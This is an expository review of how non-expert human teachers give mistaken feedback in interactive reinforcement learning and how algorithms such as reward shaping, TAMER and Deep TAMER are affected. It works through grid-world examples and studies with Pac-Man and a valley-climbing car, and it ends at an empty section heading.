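# Mistaken feedback from non-expert teachers in interactive reinforcement learning

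## Training an agent with feedback from a person

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher scores. In interactive reinforcement learning, a person, the teacher, watches the agent and praises, punishes, advises or corrects it, which can save the agent many failed attempts. Most people who might teach an agent are not specialists. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) treat it as a principle of the field that a teacher should need neither programming skills nor deep expertise in the problem. Teachers without that expertise will give some wrong feedback.

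### A gripper, a cup and sixteen squares

In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz trained a robot arm to pick up a cup from a table divided into a 4-by-4 grid. The gripper hovers over one square at a time. It can move one square north, south, east or west, or reach down and try to grasp.

The square under the gripper is the *state*, and the five things the gripper can do are its *actions*. That makes 80 state-action pairs, and to learn the task, the agent has to find out which are worth choosing. The *task reward* is the score the environment gives. A successful grasp earns +100, a grasp that misses the cup earns −10, and every other action earns −1. An *episode* is one attempt at the task. It ends with the first grasp or after 16 actions, and running out of actions also earns −10. The agent's *policy* is its probability of taking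 each action in each state.

Researchers model a reinforcement learning problem as a Markov decision process, written (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states, A is the set of actions, T gives the probability of reaching each next state after an action, and R is the reward function. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes rewards count for less the later they arrive.

Reward scores one action. *Value* adds up everything that follows from it. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, define the value of an action, for an agent that follows a given policy afterwards, as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the states that might come next. On the grid each move leads to one definite square, so that average drops out and the value of action a in state s is simply

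$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,V(s')$$

where V(s′) is the value of the state that comes next. With γ = 0.9, the setting in the robot experiment, the numbers are easy to work out by hand. Directly above the cup the best action is to grasp, worth 100. One square away the best action is the step towards the cup, worth −1 + 0.9 × 100 = 89. Two squares away the best step is worth 79.1, and three squares away about 70.2. Now put the gripper one square west of the cup. Moving east is worth 89, moving west about 70.2 (because the gripper then has to come back), and grasping at once −10. An agent that had these figures would only need to pick the largest.

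Until the first successful grasp, the agent receives a reward of −1 for every step, whether towards the cup or away from it, so it has to reach the right square and grasp there by chance. Such sparse rewards are easy to specify, but agents learn slowly from them. A teacher can help by calling each step "good" if it moved the gripper nearer to the cup and "bad" if it did not. In the experiment, a camera and an object-recognition program applied this rule, but a person with two buttons could apply it just as well.

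### What each kind of feedback asks of the teacher

Pressing "good" or "bad" is *evaluative feedback*. Najar and Chetouani list many forms of it, from a number between −1 and 1 to spoken praise, gestures and brain signals, though a plain +1 or −1 is common. The teacher has to recognise a good action after seeing it, but doesn't need to be able to perform the task. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where an agent trained with evaluative feedback became better at the task than the people who had trained it.

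With *action advice*, the teacher names the action to take next, such as "east". This gives the agent more information than a verdict does, because "bad" rules out only one of the five actions, while "east" rules out the other four. Bignold and colleagues put the amount at log₂ of the number of actions, or about 2.3 bits per piece of advice on the grid, compared with 1 bit for a verdict. But the teacher must know the right action before the agent moves and enter it in time. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021), in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, add that such advice assumes the teacher already has a nearly optimal policy in mind.

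A *correction* comes while the agent is acting or just afterwards. For example, when the gripper drifts west, the teacher takes hold of the arm and pushes it east. The push implies that the current action is wrong and supplies a replacement, so the teacher has to imagine events that have not happened. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats this demand on the teacher as the main feature of corrective feedback. On a real arm, a push also has a direction and a strength, and the agent must infer from these what the teacher wanted.

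*Preferences* ask much less of the teacher, who watches two short recordings of the agent and picks the better one. On the grid, the teacher might choose a three-step route over a nine-step one, without grading any single step. Zhang and colleagues recommend the method for tasks where single actions are hard to judge, such as steering a simulated body with many joints. The clips they describe last one or two seconds, and in one study people had to give feedback on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes such comparisons as low-effort. The agent has more to do, however, because it gets one answer for a whole clip and has to work out which steps earned it.

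### Two ways of being a non-expert

A teacher can lack knowledge of the task. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues give the example of a person who does not understand a robotic arm's joint limits (how far each joint can turn). On the grid, this teacher would praise the shortest route to a far corner even if the elbow cannot bend that way. The same teacher may still judge moves well elsewhere on the table.

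A teacher may also know the task but not how agents learn. People praise a pupil less once the pupil has learned something. This misleads algorithms that treat each piece of feedback as a fixed grade for the action, but it better suits those that treat feedback as a comparison with the agent's current behavior. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments with synthetic feedback in which learning succeeded or failed largely depending on whether the feedback matched the interpretation built into the algorithm. The teacher usually doesn't know what that interpretation is. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also point out that human feedback always arrives after the action it concerns, and that the teacher may have had a single moment or a whole sequence in mind.

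Bignold and colleagues ran a trial that nearly separates the two kinds of ignorance. They recruited 20 university students with no experience of machine learning and gave each a five-minute introduction to a standard test problem, in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. The introduction included the best solution. Ten students then judged the car's last action, and ten recommended its next one, with half a second per step to respond. The recommendations were correct almost twice as often as the judgments. Ignorance of the task does not explain the gap well, since all the students had heard the solution and those who judged actions had, if anything, rated their own understanding higher at the start.

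The researchers suspect that late key presses explain the result. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, so a judgment given one step late usually gets applied to a different action from the one the teacher meant, whereas advice such as "accelerate left" tends to be right for the next step too. They did not test this directly, and each group had only ten people. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the feedback easiest for a teacher to give will also be the most accurate.

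### Defining a wrong signal

To say that a signal is wrong, one needs a correct signal to compare it with. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues provide one by extending the Markov decision process to what they call an Imperfect Feedback MDP, the list (S, A, T, R, F*, F, γ). F*(s,a) is the correct feedback for taking action a in state s. F(s,a) is the feedback that the teacher actually gives. A *corruption function* Γ turns one into the other:

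$$F(s,a) = \Gamma(F^*(s,a))$$

By one definition, feedback is correct if it leads the agent to the best policy for the task reward R and is higher for better actions. On the grid, the correct feedback F* can be +1 for a step that brings the gripper nearer to the cup and for a grasp directly above it, and −1 for everything else. A mistake is any press where the person's feedback F differs from F*.

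Kessler Faulkner and colleagues took the corruption function from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), where the reward itself is unreliable. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues leave the task reward intact and corrupt only the feedback.

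The formula has to be read slightly generously, with Γ varying by state and action as well as by the value of F*. If Γ depended only on that value, and the value could only be +1 or −1, Γ could only leave all feedback unchanged, flip all of it, or make it all "good" or all "bad", so it could not describe a teacher who errs only near the far corner. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues clearly intend the broader reading, since they argue that correctness often depends on both state and action. Everitt and colleagues likewise let their function differ from state to state. Γ must also allow for chance if it is to cover a teacher who errs one time in ten.

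A more substantive limitation is that the definition measures the teacher against the task reward, R. Suppose the teacher wants the gripper to go around a vase that the designer forgot to include in R. Pressing "bad" on the direct route then counts as an error, even though the teacher made no mistake. This matters little when teacher and designer want the same thing, but more when no one can write R down. Metz and colleagues note that a true reward function may not exist for some subjective judgements.

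### Slips, misjudgements and where they fall

A mistake can be a *slip*, where the teacher judges the action correctly but sends the wrong signal, or a *misjudgement*, where the teacher sends the intended signal but has judged the action wrongly. Either kind can occur on the grid as a *random error*, which affects each signal independently with the same probability, or as a *systematic error*, which recurs in the same states or for the same actions.

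| | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| **Slip** | The teacher means "good" and now and then hits the "bad" key, on any square. | The teacher reacts late, so wherever the gripper ought to turn, "east" arrives one square too far along. |
| **Misjudgement** | The teacher occasionally glances away and guesses wrongly whether the last step went nearer to the cup. | The arm hides the cup from certain squares, so the teacher takes good steps there for bad ones. |

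Both systematic cases resemble errors found in the experiments. Bignold and colleagues mapped the errors of the students who recommended actions and found them concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action switches direction. They attributed these errors to delay rather than poor knowledge. In an initial test by Kessler Faulkner and colleagues, the gripper completely blocked the camera's view of the cup in 25% of the states (4 of the 16 squares) and partly blocked it in another 12.5%. When the cup was hidden, the program could not detect that the gripper was getting closer, so it could return "bad" for a correct step.

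A single *error rate*, the share of signals that are wrong, doesn't distinguish random mistakes from repeated ones. Suppose a teacher errs at random on 10% of signals. If the agent collects five signals on the same step and goes with the majority, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. Another teacher may be wrong about 8 of the 80 state-action pairs every time and right about the other 72. If all pairs come up equally often, the error rate is again 10%, but all five signals on any of those 8 pairs will be wrong. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes combining feedback from several non-expert trainers of varying reliability, which should help with mistakes they make independently. It would help much less if they all sat on the same side of the table and the arm blocked their view.

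Many methods assume that errors are random. They commonly use a single number C, the *consistency*, for the probability that any given signal is correct, so the error rate is 1 − C, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues object that mistakes in practice often depend on the state and action. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes research that likewise looks for local failures of supervision rather than uniform noise.

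### Why one signal cannot reveal its own error

The agent receives F but not F*. Suppose the gripper moves east and the teacher presses "bad". The agent receives −1 whether the step was bad or the feedback was mistaken. The probability it should assign to the step having been good depends on the value of C it assumes. If it initially considered good and bad equally likely, that probability should be 10% with C = 0.9 and 40% with C = 0.6.

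More presses do not necessarily settle the question. Everitt and colleagues proved this for corrupt rewards. If the true reward function is reversed, so that the best states become the worst, and the corruption function is adjusted to undo the reversal, the agent observes the same rewards as before. It cannot tell the two cases apart, however much data it collects. If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, then in the worst case any policy falls short of the best achievable reward by at least half as much as the worst policy does. The same argument applies to the grid when the agent has only feedback to learn from. A reliable teacher who wants the gripper at the cup sends the same presses as a teacher who wants it kept away and has mixed up the two buttons.

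The agent therefore needs either an assumption about how teachers err or another source of information. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues use the task reward. After a grasp, the robot checks whether its fingers have closed completely; if they have not, the cup is between them. Their algorithm, REPaIR, builds on this check. But the check comes only at the end of an episode and scores the route as a whole. Three steps and a successful grasp give a total reward of 97. If one false "bad" sends the gripper on a detour of two extra steps, the total is 95, and an agent that has never tried the shorter route has little evidence that any of the presses was wrong.

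## How and how often people give the wrong signal

### Measured error rates

An algorithm that uses the consistency C needs a value for it, and designers sometimes choose one without measuring it. For example, in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) assumed that the people training their agent were right 70% of the time, feedback they considered significantly flawed but still useful. To count real errors, researchers need a task where they know the correct answer at every step, so they can check each of the teacher's signals against it.

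Bignold and colleagues ran a trial in which people taught a weak-engined car to rock its way out of a valley. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a later paper from the same group, reports that the ten students who judged the car's last action were right 48.47% of the time, while the ten who recommended its next action were right 94.87% of the time. Bignold and colleagues calculated that if the two methods were equally accurate, a gap this large would occur by chance about twice in 100 billion trials. They loosened their threshold for statistical significance because the groups were small, but this result would pass any commonly used threshold. The exact percentages are less certain, since each comes from ten people and one task.

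A student choosing between "good" and "bad" by coin toss would have been right half the time, so the judgments gave the agent almost no information about the actions it credited them to.

Published error rates for human teachers seem to be rare, and recent work has added few. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports two error rates, both for experts. Participants compared recordings of a simulated one-legged robot, the Hopper, as it learned to move forward. They spent 21 minutes using each of two interfaces, one that showed recordings in pairs and one that let them compare whole groups.

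| Teachers | Signal | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 students | "good" or "bad" for the last action | 51.5% |
| 10 students | recommended next action | 5.1% |
| Experts | preference between two recordings | 12.8% |
| Experts | preferences within a group of recordings | 10.8% |

Non-experts would probably make more mistakes than the experts did, but these figures give no way to estimate how many more.

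Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025), in *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, counted how often people praised and criticised a robot, but did not mark which signals were mistaken. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, asked 34 people how they would help a robot that was learning, but gave them no way to teach it. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people sorted recordings into rating classes, and some put only one recording in a class. The paper warns that a method tested only on simulated feedback may fail on the inconsistencies and biases of real people. But simulating a teacher realistically is hard without measured rates of mistaken feedback.

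### The wrong button and the late press

In an experiment with the video game Pac-Man, Cederborg and colleagues asked people to press "c" for a correct action and "b" for a bad one. Only the "v" key separates these two on an English keyboard. Someone who aimed for "c" and hit "b" would leave the same record as someone who thought the action was bad, so researchers cannot tell from a log of key presses how often this happens. Documented counts of such slips are hard to find.

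Accidental slips are also the easiest error to program. The simulated teachers in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* replace the right recommendation with a wrong one with a fixed probability, wherever the car is. This is a reasonable model of slips but a poor model of late reactions, because lateness does more damage in some places than in others.

There is better evidence for late presses, which Bignold and colleagues suspect in the valley trial. They scored each press against the action it landed on. If the agent acted at random and half of its actions were right, a student who judged every action perfectly but always one step late would also score 50%. The pattern of errors fits this explanation, because the accuracy of the judgments varied widely from one state to another with no obvious order, as it would if it depended on what the agent happened to do next.

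Delay may be only part of the explanation. A student judging an action has to assess the car's position, speed and what it just did, while a student recommending one can follow a rule, such as accelerating in one direction until the car stops and then switching. Bignold and colleagues also mention this difference. A trial in which the car waited for each answer would help separate the two explanations, because it would remove the time pressure without making the judgment simpler.

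### Not knowing the agent's limits

The teacher in Kessler Faulkner and colleagues' example does not understand a robot arm's joint limits, so the mistake recurs each time the arm approaches the same corner. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a person who has misjudged an action in a given state may be more likely to misjudge it again, but their algorithm treats each judgment as independent.

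The answers in Hilpert and colleagues' study suggest a different misunderstanding, about what an agent can learn from. Participants watched recordings of two simulated robots, one cleaning a room and the other pushing a box of medication across a table. The cleaning robot used tabular Q-learning, which stores one number for each combination of state and action and adjusts it after each move. Participants suggested giving this robot a map of the room or telling it where the dirt and the vases were, but a table of action values cannot store such facts.

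Hilpert and colleagues argue that problems arise when a teacher wants to change the robot's design but the interface accepts only feedback on its behaviour. A teacher who thinks the robot needs a map might press "bad" to say so, and the robot would treat the press as negative feedback on its last move.

### Punishing a good alternative

Many tasks have several good solutions, and a teacher who knows only one may punish the others. In the cup-grasping task, a gripper one square west and one square north of the cup can reach it by going east and then south, or south and then east. Both routes take two moves, so both first steps are worth 79.1. A teacher who always goes east first would call the step south "bad".

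Wherever the cup stands on the 4-by-4 grid, nine squares differ from its square in both row and column. Each of the nine has two equally good moves, and this teacher punishes one of them. The teacher therefore gives a systematically wrong signal for 9 of the 80 state-action pairs, an error rate of about 11% if all pairs come up equally often.

Cederborg and colleagues compared a simulated teacher with this defect to real people. In their version of Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating pellets and avoiding a ghost. Each pellet adds 10 points, eating them all adds 500, getting caught subtracts 500, and each time step subtracts 1.

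The 26 volunteers, from a university campus, played the game for five minutes, judged a practice video, and then judged two more five-minute videos, one from each of two boards. The experimenters had played the recorded games, sometimes winning and sometimes losing. Pac-Man paused after each action to give people time to judge it. The instructions at this stage explained the two keys but not what silence meant. Each volunteer then received one of two sets of instructions about silence and judged the same two videos again, mirrored so that the games looked new.

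The researchers made the simulated teacher by having a program learn one policy that always wins. The simulated teacher judged the same videos. It gave "good" when the player did what its policy would have done and "bad" when the player did something else. It gave no feedback on state-action pairs that had not come up while the program was learning.

A new agent then learned each board over 1,000 games from both the points and one teacher's signals. The researchers scored a set of signals by the agent's expected points if it always took the action it favoured most, averaged over the 1,000 games. Every agent eventually masters these boards, so a higher average means faster learning.

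| Source of the signals | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated teacher with one winning policy | 444 | 372 |
| People, open instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People who heard that silence means "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| People who heard that silence means "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

The researchers had expected the simulated teacher to do best, but they found that it had criticised moves that belonged to other ways of winning. Its feedback was still useful because it was right in the most dangerous situations, where only one move escapes the ghost. It also never advised moving into the ghost. In other situations, its criticism probably did more harm than the same kind of criticism would do on the grid. The teacher could judge only the moves in the videos, so it often called a winning move "bad" without getting a chance to praise the move it preferred.

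The human teachers' advantage on these two boards looks solid. The published margins of error are very small, partly because Cederborg and colleagues counted each person's 30 learning runs as separate observations. But even if all the spread in scores came from differences between people, the 95% margin of error for the human average on board 3 would be about 22 points, which is smaller than the 41-point gap between the human and simulated teachers. The reason for the advantage is less certain. Cederborg and colleagues think people did better because they recognised many ways of winning, but the faulty signals described in the paper came from the simulated teacher. A different winning policy might also have produced a better simulated teacher.

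Cruz, Magg and colleagues (2019), in *Improving interactive reinforcement learning*, found a similar weakness in simulated teachers that advise learners on which action to take. Their robot had to wipe both halves of a table and move a cup out of the way, which it could do by a shorter or a longer route. One prospective teacher had mostly practised the shorter route. It collected the most reward of the three agents they examined closely, but it had never visited some states. Its advice in those states would have been arbitrary, because the agents started with random values for every action. Another prospective teacher had practised both routes about equally and earned less reward, but learners that took its advice collected more reward and learned faster. So a teacher's own score can be a poor guide to how good its advice will be in unfamiliar states.

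In both experiments, the mistaken feedback came from a program. The nearest evidence about people comes from Hilpert and colleagues, whose participants often cared about how a robot moved as well as whether it succeeded. Some wanted it to work horizontally or vertically, or to slow down. A person with such a preference might well punish a messy route that reached the goal, which would be an error judged by the task reward alone.

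Researchers have disagreed about how common the problem is. *Policy Shaping* (2013) introduced the algorithm that Cederborg and colleagues later tested with people. The algorithm assumes that a human teacher knows only one best action in each state. A reviewer thought this assumption was too strong. The algorithm's developers replied that they expected a person to choose one action far more often than the others, even where several are equally good. That may be true of someone who recommends actions, but someone who judges moves while watching a game can approve of a move they wouldn't make themselves.

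### Too much praise

On average, 66.22% of the students' judgments of the car's actions in the valley were positive, with individual rates ranging from 57.14% to 100%. Only 48.47% of the judgments were correct, so at least about 18 in every 100 must have praised a wrong action, even if every correct judgment was positive. Some of this praise was probably meant for an earlier action but arrived late.

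A high share of praise is clearer evidence of bias when the agent is plainly failing, because an agent that usually acts well deserves frequent praise. Eggers and colleagues cite an experiment by Knox and Stone in which 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to an agent that played Tetris terribly. They also point out that excessive praise can trap an agent in a loop of poor moves.

Eggers and colleagues wanted to know whether a cute robot would get even more praise. They attached a screen with a face to a robot whose arm picked up a soft toy and put it down at a target. One face had large eyes low on the screen, like an infant's, and the control face had smaller eyes higher up. The 14 participants rated the infant-like face 4.0 out of 5 for cuteness on average and the control face 2.79. For each face, they watched recordings of two successful attempts and two failures, and pressed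 "p" for positive feedback or "n" for negative.

The average ratio of positive to negative signals was 2.65 for the cute robot and 1.71 for the control. Some participants encouraged both robots, and one said the robot "is trying his best". The difference between the ratios was not statistically significant at the 5% level. A one-sided test for an increase gave p = 0.061, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. The study was also small and each participant saw a random selection of recordings, so a few unusually good or bad attempts could have shifted the ratios.

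A higher ratio also doesn't show by itself that the feedback got worse. A failed attempt can include many good movements, and a strict teacher can be wrong too. To find out whether cuteness causes errors, the researchers would have to decide which movements deserved praise and then compare the participants' signals with those judgments.

### Encouragement and comments on the future

People sometimes praise a learner to motivate it rather than to judge its last action. Cederborg and colleagues describe research by Thomaz and Breazeal, who found that people used the evaluation channel this way. People did so less when they had a separate button for encouragement, which is good evidence that they had meant some of their earlier "good" signals as encouragement.

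People also give feedback on what they expect the agent to do next. Suppose the gripper moves west, away from the cup, and the teacher, thinking it is about to turn round, presses "good" to encourage it. The feedback then reinforces the move west, because that was the agent's most recent action. Knox, Breazeal and Stone designed an algorithm for learning from feedback intended for future actions. In the answers Hilpert and colleagues collected, people likewise evaluated both what the robot had done and what they assumed it would do.

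Some signals arrive late, but those about future actions arrive early. Shifting every signal back by one step would correct some of the late signals, but it would move the early ones even further from the actions they concern.

### Distraction and fatigue

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) notes that people can have short attention spans and misunderstand tasks. Someone who misunderstands the task keeps sending wrong signals, while someone who looks away may send nothing, or may look back and guess what the agent did.

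It is unclear how much fatigue raises the error rate. Teachers tend to give less feedback as training goes on, perhaps because they get tired. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) suggests that people also respond to the agent's progress and see less need to comment once it behaves well. These two explanations can't be separated by counting signals alone.

The Pac-Man results offer a weak test of whether fatigue makes feedback worse. Each volunteer judged 25 minutes of video in all, and the judgments under the new instructions always came last. If fatigue had seriously damaged the feedback, both groups should have done worse by then. But the group told that silence meant "could do better" scored 459 and 410, almost the same as the 462 and 413 under the earlier, open instructions. The new instructions could have masked some fatigue, and half an hour with pauses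 is not demanding. A long session with half a second per answer might give a very different result.

### Feedback that depends on the past

A signal can look wrong because the teacher is judging the learner's progress. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* describes an experiment in which online workers trained a virtual dog to walk from tile to tile, rating each action on a sliding scale. The researchers decided in advance whether the dog would behave badly, tolerably or well in the first two episodes. In the final episode, it always behaved tolerably. People tended to rate its first step in that episode positively if it had behaved badly before, and negatively if it had behaved tolerably or well.

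These ratings make sense as comments on improvement. But in the Imperfect Feedback MDP, correct feedback depends only on the state and the action. Under that definition, if one group praises a step and another criticizes it, researchers would have to count at least one group as mistaken. Hilpert and colleagues found that people also comment on improvement when they describe robots. One participant noted that a robot's aim "has improved a lot", which can be true even if the robot still misses.

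Skilled trainers change their feedback on purpose. A reviewer of *Policy Shaping* gave the example of a trainer teaching a rat to pull a chain, who first rewards the rat for going near the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. The reviewer asked how the algorithm would handle feedback from a person who taught an agent this way.

The paper replies that the feedback only guides the agent's exploration. While the person gives feedback, the agent also learns from the task reward which actions lead to reward, and it can rely on this once the feedback stops. This answer is reasonable if the agent reaches the goal while the teacher is still helping. It works less well on the grid before the first successful grasp, when good and bad steps receive the same reward.

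It also matters whether the trainer stops praising the early step or starts punishing it. For each action in each state, the algorithm uses the number of positive signals minus the number of negative ones. Giving no signal doesn't change that difference. But if the trainer presses "bad" because the rat is still only standing near the chain, each press cancels an earlier "good", even though the rat still has to go to the chain.

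### What silence means

The Pac-Man volunteers gave no signal 30% of the time on average, even though the game paused after every action. In the valley task, where the car did not wait, the students judged only 26.86% of its steps and recommended an action on 47.316%. The tasks and the people differed, so this comparison is weak evidence, but the students probably missed some steps because they ran out of time.

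Silence can also be deliberate. Several participants in the study by Hilpert and colleagues said they would leave the robot alone, for different reasons. One thought the robot had mastered its task, another expected it to manage by itself ("by now you should know it"), and a third had run out of ideas ("I have reached the end of my wisdom"). A robot would receive the same silence in all three cases, and also if the person had left the room.

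Cederborg and colleagues tried to fix the meaning of silence by telling 13 of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take it to mean "no mistake". These volunteers could stay silent when Pac-Man was doing reasonably well. They were to press "bad" whenever it could have done better, and "correct" only when they were sure it had taken the best action. Scores were lower than under the open instructions, at 447 compared with 462 on board 2 and 371 compared with 413 on board 3.

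The other 13 were told the opposite, that silence would count as a sign that Pac-Man could have done better. They were told to press "correct" for reasonably good actions and "bad" only for serious mistakes. The difference in instructions had little effect on the scores.

Cederborg and colleagues suggest that people may naturally use silence as approval, and that interfering with this habit makes their feedback worse. The wording of the instructions is another possible reason. The first group was told to punish anything short of the best action, which is close to what the simulated teacher did, and its scores were close to the simulated teacher's 444 and 372. The other instructions let people approve of any reasonable move.

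The researchers also varied how the agent interpreted silence, using the feedback that people had given under the open instructions. The agent learned better when it treated silence as "good". This worked better than treating silence as "bad", even with feedback from people who had been told that silence would mean "could do better".

The videos favoured interpreting silence as approval because the moves in them were better than random. A player who moves at random almost always dies, whereas the experimenters won some of their recorded games. When Cederborg and colleagues labelled every recorded move "good", with no human judgment, the agent learned significantly better than when they labelled every move "bad". Treating silence as approval could therefore have helped even if people's silences meant nothing. If a teacher watches a beginner make mostly bad moves, the same rule could reward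 the mistakes. Cederborg and colleagues say they would need tests in other kinds of task to settle what people mean by silence.

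## What one wrong signal does to the learner

The gripper is one square west of the cup. It correctly moves east, but the teacher presses "bad". The harm depends on how the learning algorithm uses this feedback. Some algorithms add it to the task reward. TAMER uses it to learn to predict the teacher's feedback, COACH uses it to change the policy directly, and Advise treats it as evidence about whether the move was right.

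### Feedback added to the task reward

After each move, Q-learning shifts the stored value of the action, Q(s,a), towards a new estimate, made up of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The learning rate α sets how far the value moves. The simplest way to include a teacher's feedback is to add h to the reward r for each "good" and subtract h for each "bad".

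Suppose the agent has correctly learned that moving east is worth 89 and that the best alternative, a detour round the north side, is worth about 70.2. Let α be 0.5. If h = 1, the false "bad" lowers r from −1 to −2. The new estimate is −2 + 90 = 88, so the stored value drops from 89 to 88.5 and the gripper still moves east. If h = 100, the new estimate is −101 + 90 = −11. The stored value drops to 39, which is below 70.2, so the gripper starts taking the detour.

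The error also spreads to earlier squares, because the agent values each square by the best action available there. This square's value has dropped from 89 to 70.2, so the estimate for stepping onto it from further west starts to fall from 79.1 towards 62.2. The detour limits this drop, and more of the penalty would pass back from a square with no decent alternative.

If the penalty applies only once, later visits erase its effect. Two unpunished moves east raise the stored value from 39 to 64 and then to 76.5, which is above the detour's value again. But some designs apply the same press many times. In the version of reward shaping that *Policy Shaping* tested, the agent stores each press and adds it to the reward on later visits, with a weight that shrinks by 0.001 per time step. One mistaken press can therefore lower the reward for hundreds of steps.

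Wrong praise causes a different problem here, because the agent can collect it repeatedly. Suppose the teacher always praises the step west from this square, wrongly, and the step back east, rightly. The gripper can then shuttle between the two squares and collect h − 1 per step. Without a limit on episode length, that is worth 10(h − 1), while going to the cup and grasping it is worth 89 + 1.9h if both actions are praised. Shuttling is worth more once h exceeds about 12. *Policy Shaping* had to set h to 1 in Frogger, a game in which a frog has to cross a road, because imperfect feedback could send the agent into infinite loops. It could keep h = 100 in Pac-Man, where the ghost breaks up such loops.

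Designers can add rewards without creating loops if the extra reward has a particular form. As Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains, the best policy stays the best if the extra reward is the discounted difference of a fixed potential:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Φ gives each state a number, its potential, such as its closeness to the cup. Along any route, the terms cancel, leaving only the potential of the starting state (if the potential is zero once the episode ends), so they don't favor one route over another. Feedback that occasionally contradicts the best policy doesn't cancel this way.

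Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and add the feedback only when the agent chooses an action. A false "bad" can still make the gripper less likely to move east, but the stored value remains 89, and the squares further west keep their correct values.

### TAMER: a model of the teacher

TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) trains an agent using a teacher's feedback instead of the task reward. Knox and Stone (2009) introduced it in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* as a way for people without programming skills to train agents. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s,a) that predicts the teacher's feedback, then picks the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone assume the teacher has already considered each action's consequences, so the agent does not look ahead.

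The agent fits Ĥ by minimizing the squared difference between prediction and feedback. If each state-action pair has a separate entry, the best fit for a pair is the average of its signals. Three correct praises and one false "bad" average 0.5, which is still higher than the prediction for any action that the teacher has punished or never judged. If the false "bad" is the only signal so far, the prediction for east is −1, and the gripper prefers every unjudged action to east.

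Most real tasks have too many states for a table, so the agent has to share what it learns between similar states, and this spreads errors too. Suppose the prediction for "east" is the sum of two numbers, one shared by all sixteen squares and one specific to each square. Both start at zero, and after each press both move by a quarter of the gap between the press and the prediction. The false "bad" takes each number to −0.25. The prediction for "east" is now −0.5 on this square and −0.25 on the other fifteen, where the teacher has never judged the move.

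Sharing also helps to repair the error. If the gripper later moves east on a different square and gets a correct "good", the prediction for the original square rises from −0.5 to about −0.19. A correct "good" on a third square brings it just above zero. So a model that generalises spreads an isolated mistake across many squares, with a small effect on each, and correct feedback on other squares can offset it. Generalising gives no such protection if the teacher makes the same mistake on all the similar squares.

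*Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple model with a neural network, and people used it to train an agent to play an Atari bowling game in 15 minutes. Deep TAMER also stores every signal for reuse in later updates. This makes better use of scarce feedback, but the network may train on a single mistaken "bad" signal many times.

### Sharing a late press among recent actions

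TAMER has to decide which action a late press refers to. Deep TAMER gives each recent action a weight, equal to the probability that the press was about that action:

$$w = \int_{t^f - t^e}^{t^f - t^s} f_{delay}(t)\,dt$$

The action lasts from time tˢ to time tᵉ, the press comes at time tᶠ, and f_delay is the assumed distribution of the teacher's delays. Warnell and colleagues treat every delay between 0.2 and 4 seconds as equally likely. The weight multiplies the squared error, so actions with larger weights influence the model more.

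Suppose each move of the gripper takes one second and the teacher presses "bad" half a second into the fifth move. The weights are then as follows.

| Move | Delay it would imply | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth (under way) | 0 to 0.5 s | 0.08 |
| Fourth | 0.5 to 1.5 s | 0.26 |
| Third | 1.5 to 2.5 s | 0.26 |
| Second | 2.5 to 3.5 s | 0.26 |
| First | 3.5 to 4.5 s | 0.13 |

If the teacher meant the fourth move, almost three quarters of the weight falls on moves the teacher wasn't judging. A correct "bad" can therefore act as a wrong signal for several good moves. This matters less if the gripper reaches the bad move by varied routes, because each neighbouring move is then blamed only occasionally, and more if the same good move always comes just before the bad one.

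*Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (2019) describes the original TAMER as splitting each feedback signal among nearby steps. Each step's label is the sum of the credits it gets from all nearby presses, so the fourth move would get a label of −0.26, whereas Deep TAMER uses a label of −1 with a weight of 0.26.

A narrower window spreads the credit over fewer moves. With delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, the same press would split the credit equally between the fourth and fifth moves. But a teacher who took 1.2 seconds after the end of a move to press the key would give that move no credit.

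### When weak praise acts as punishment

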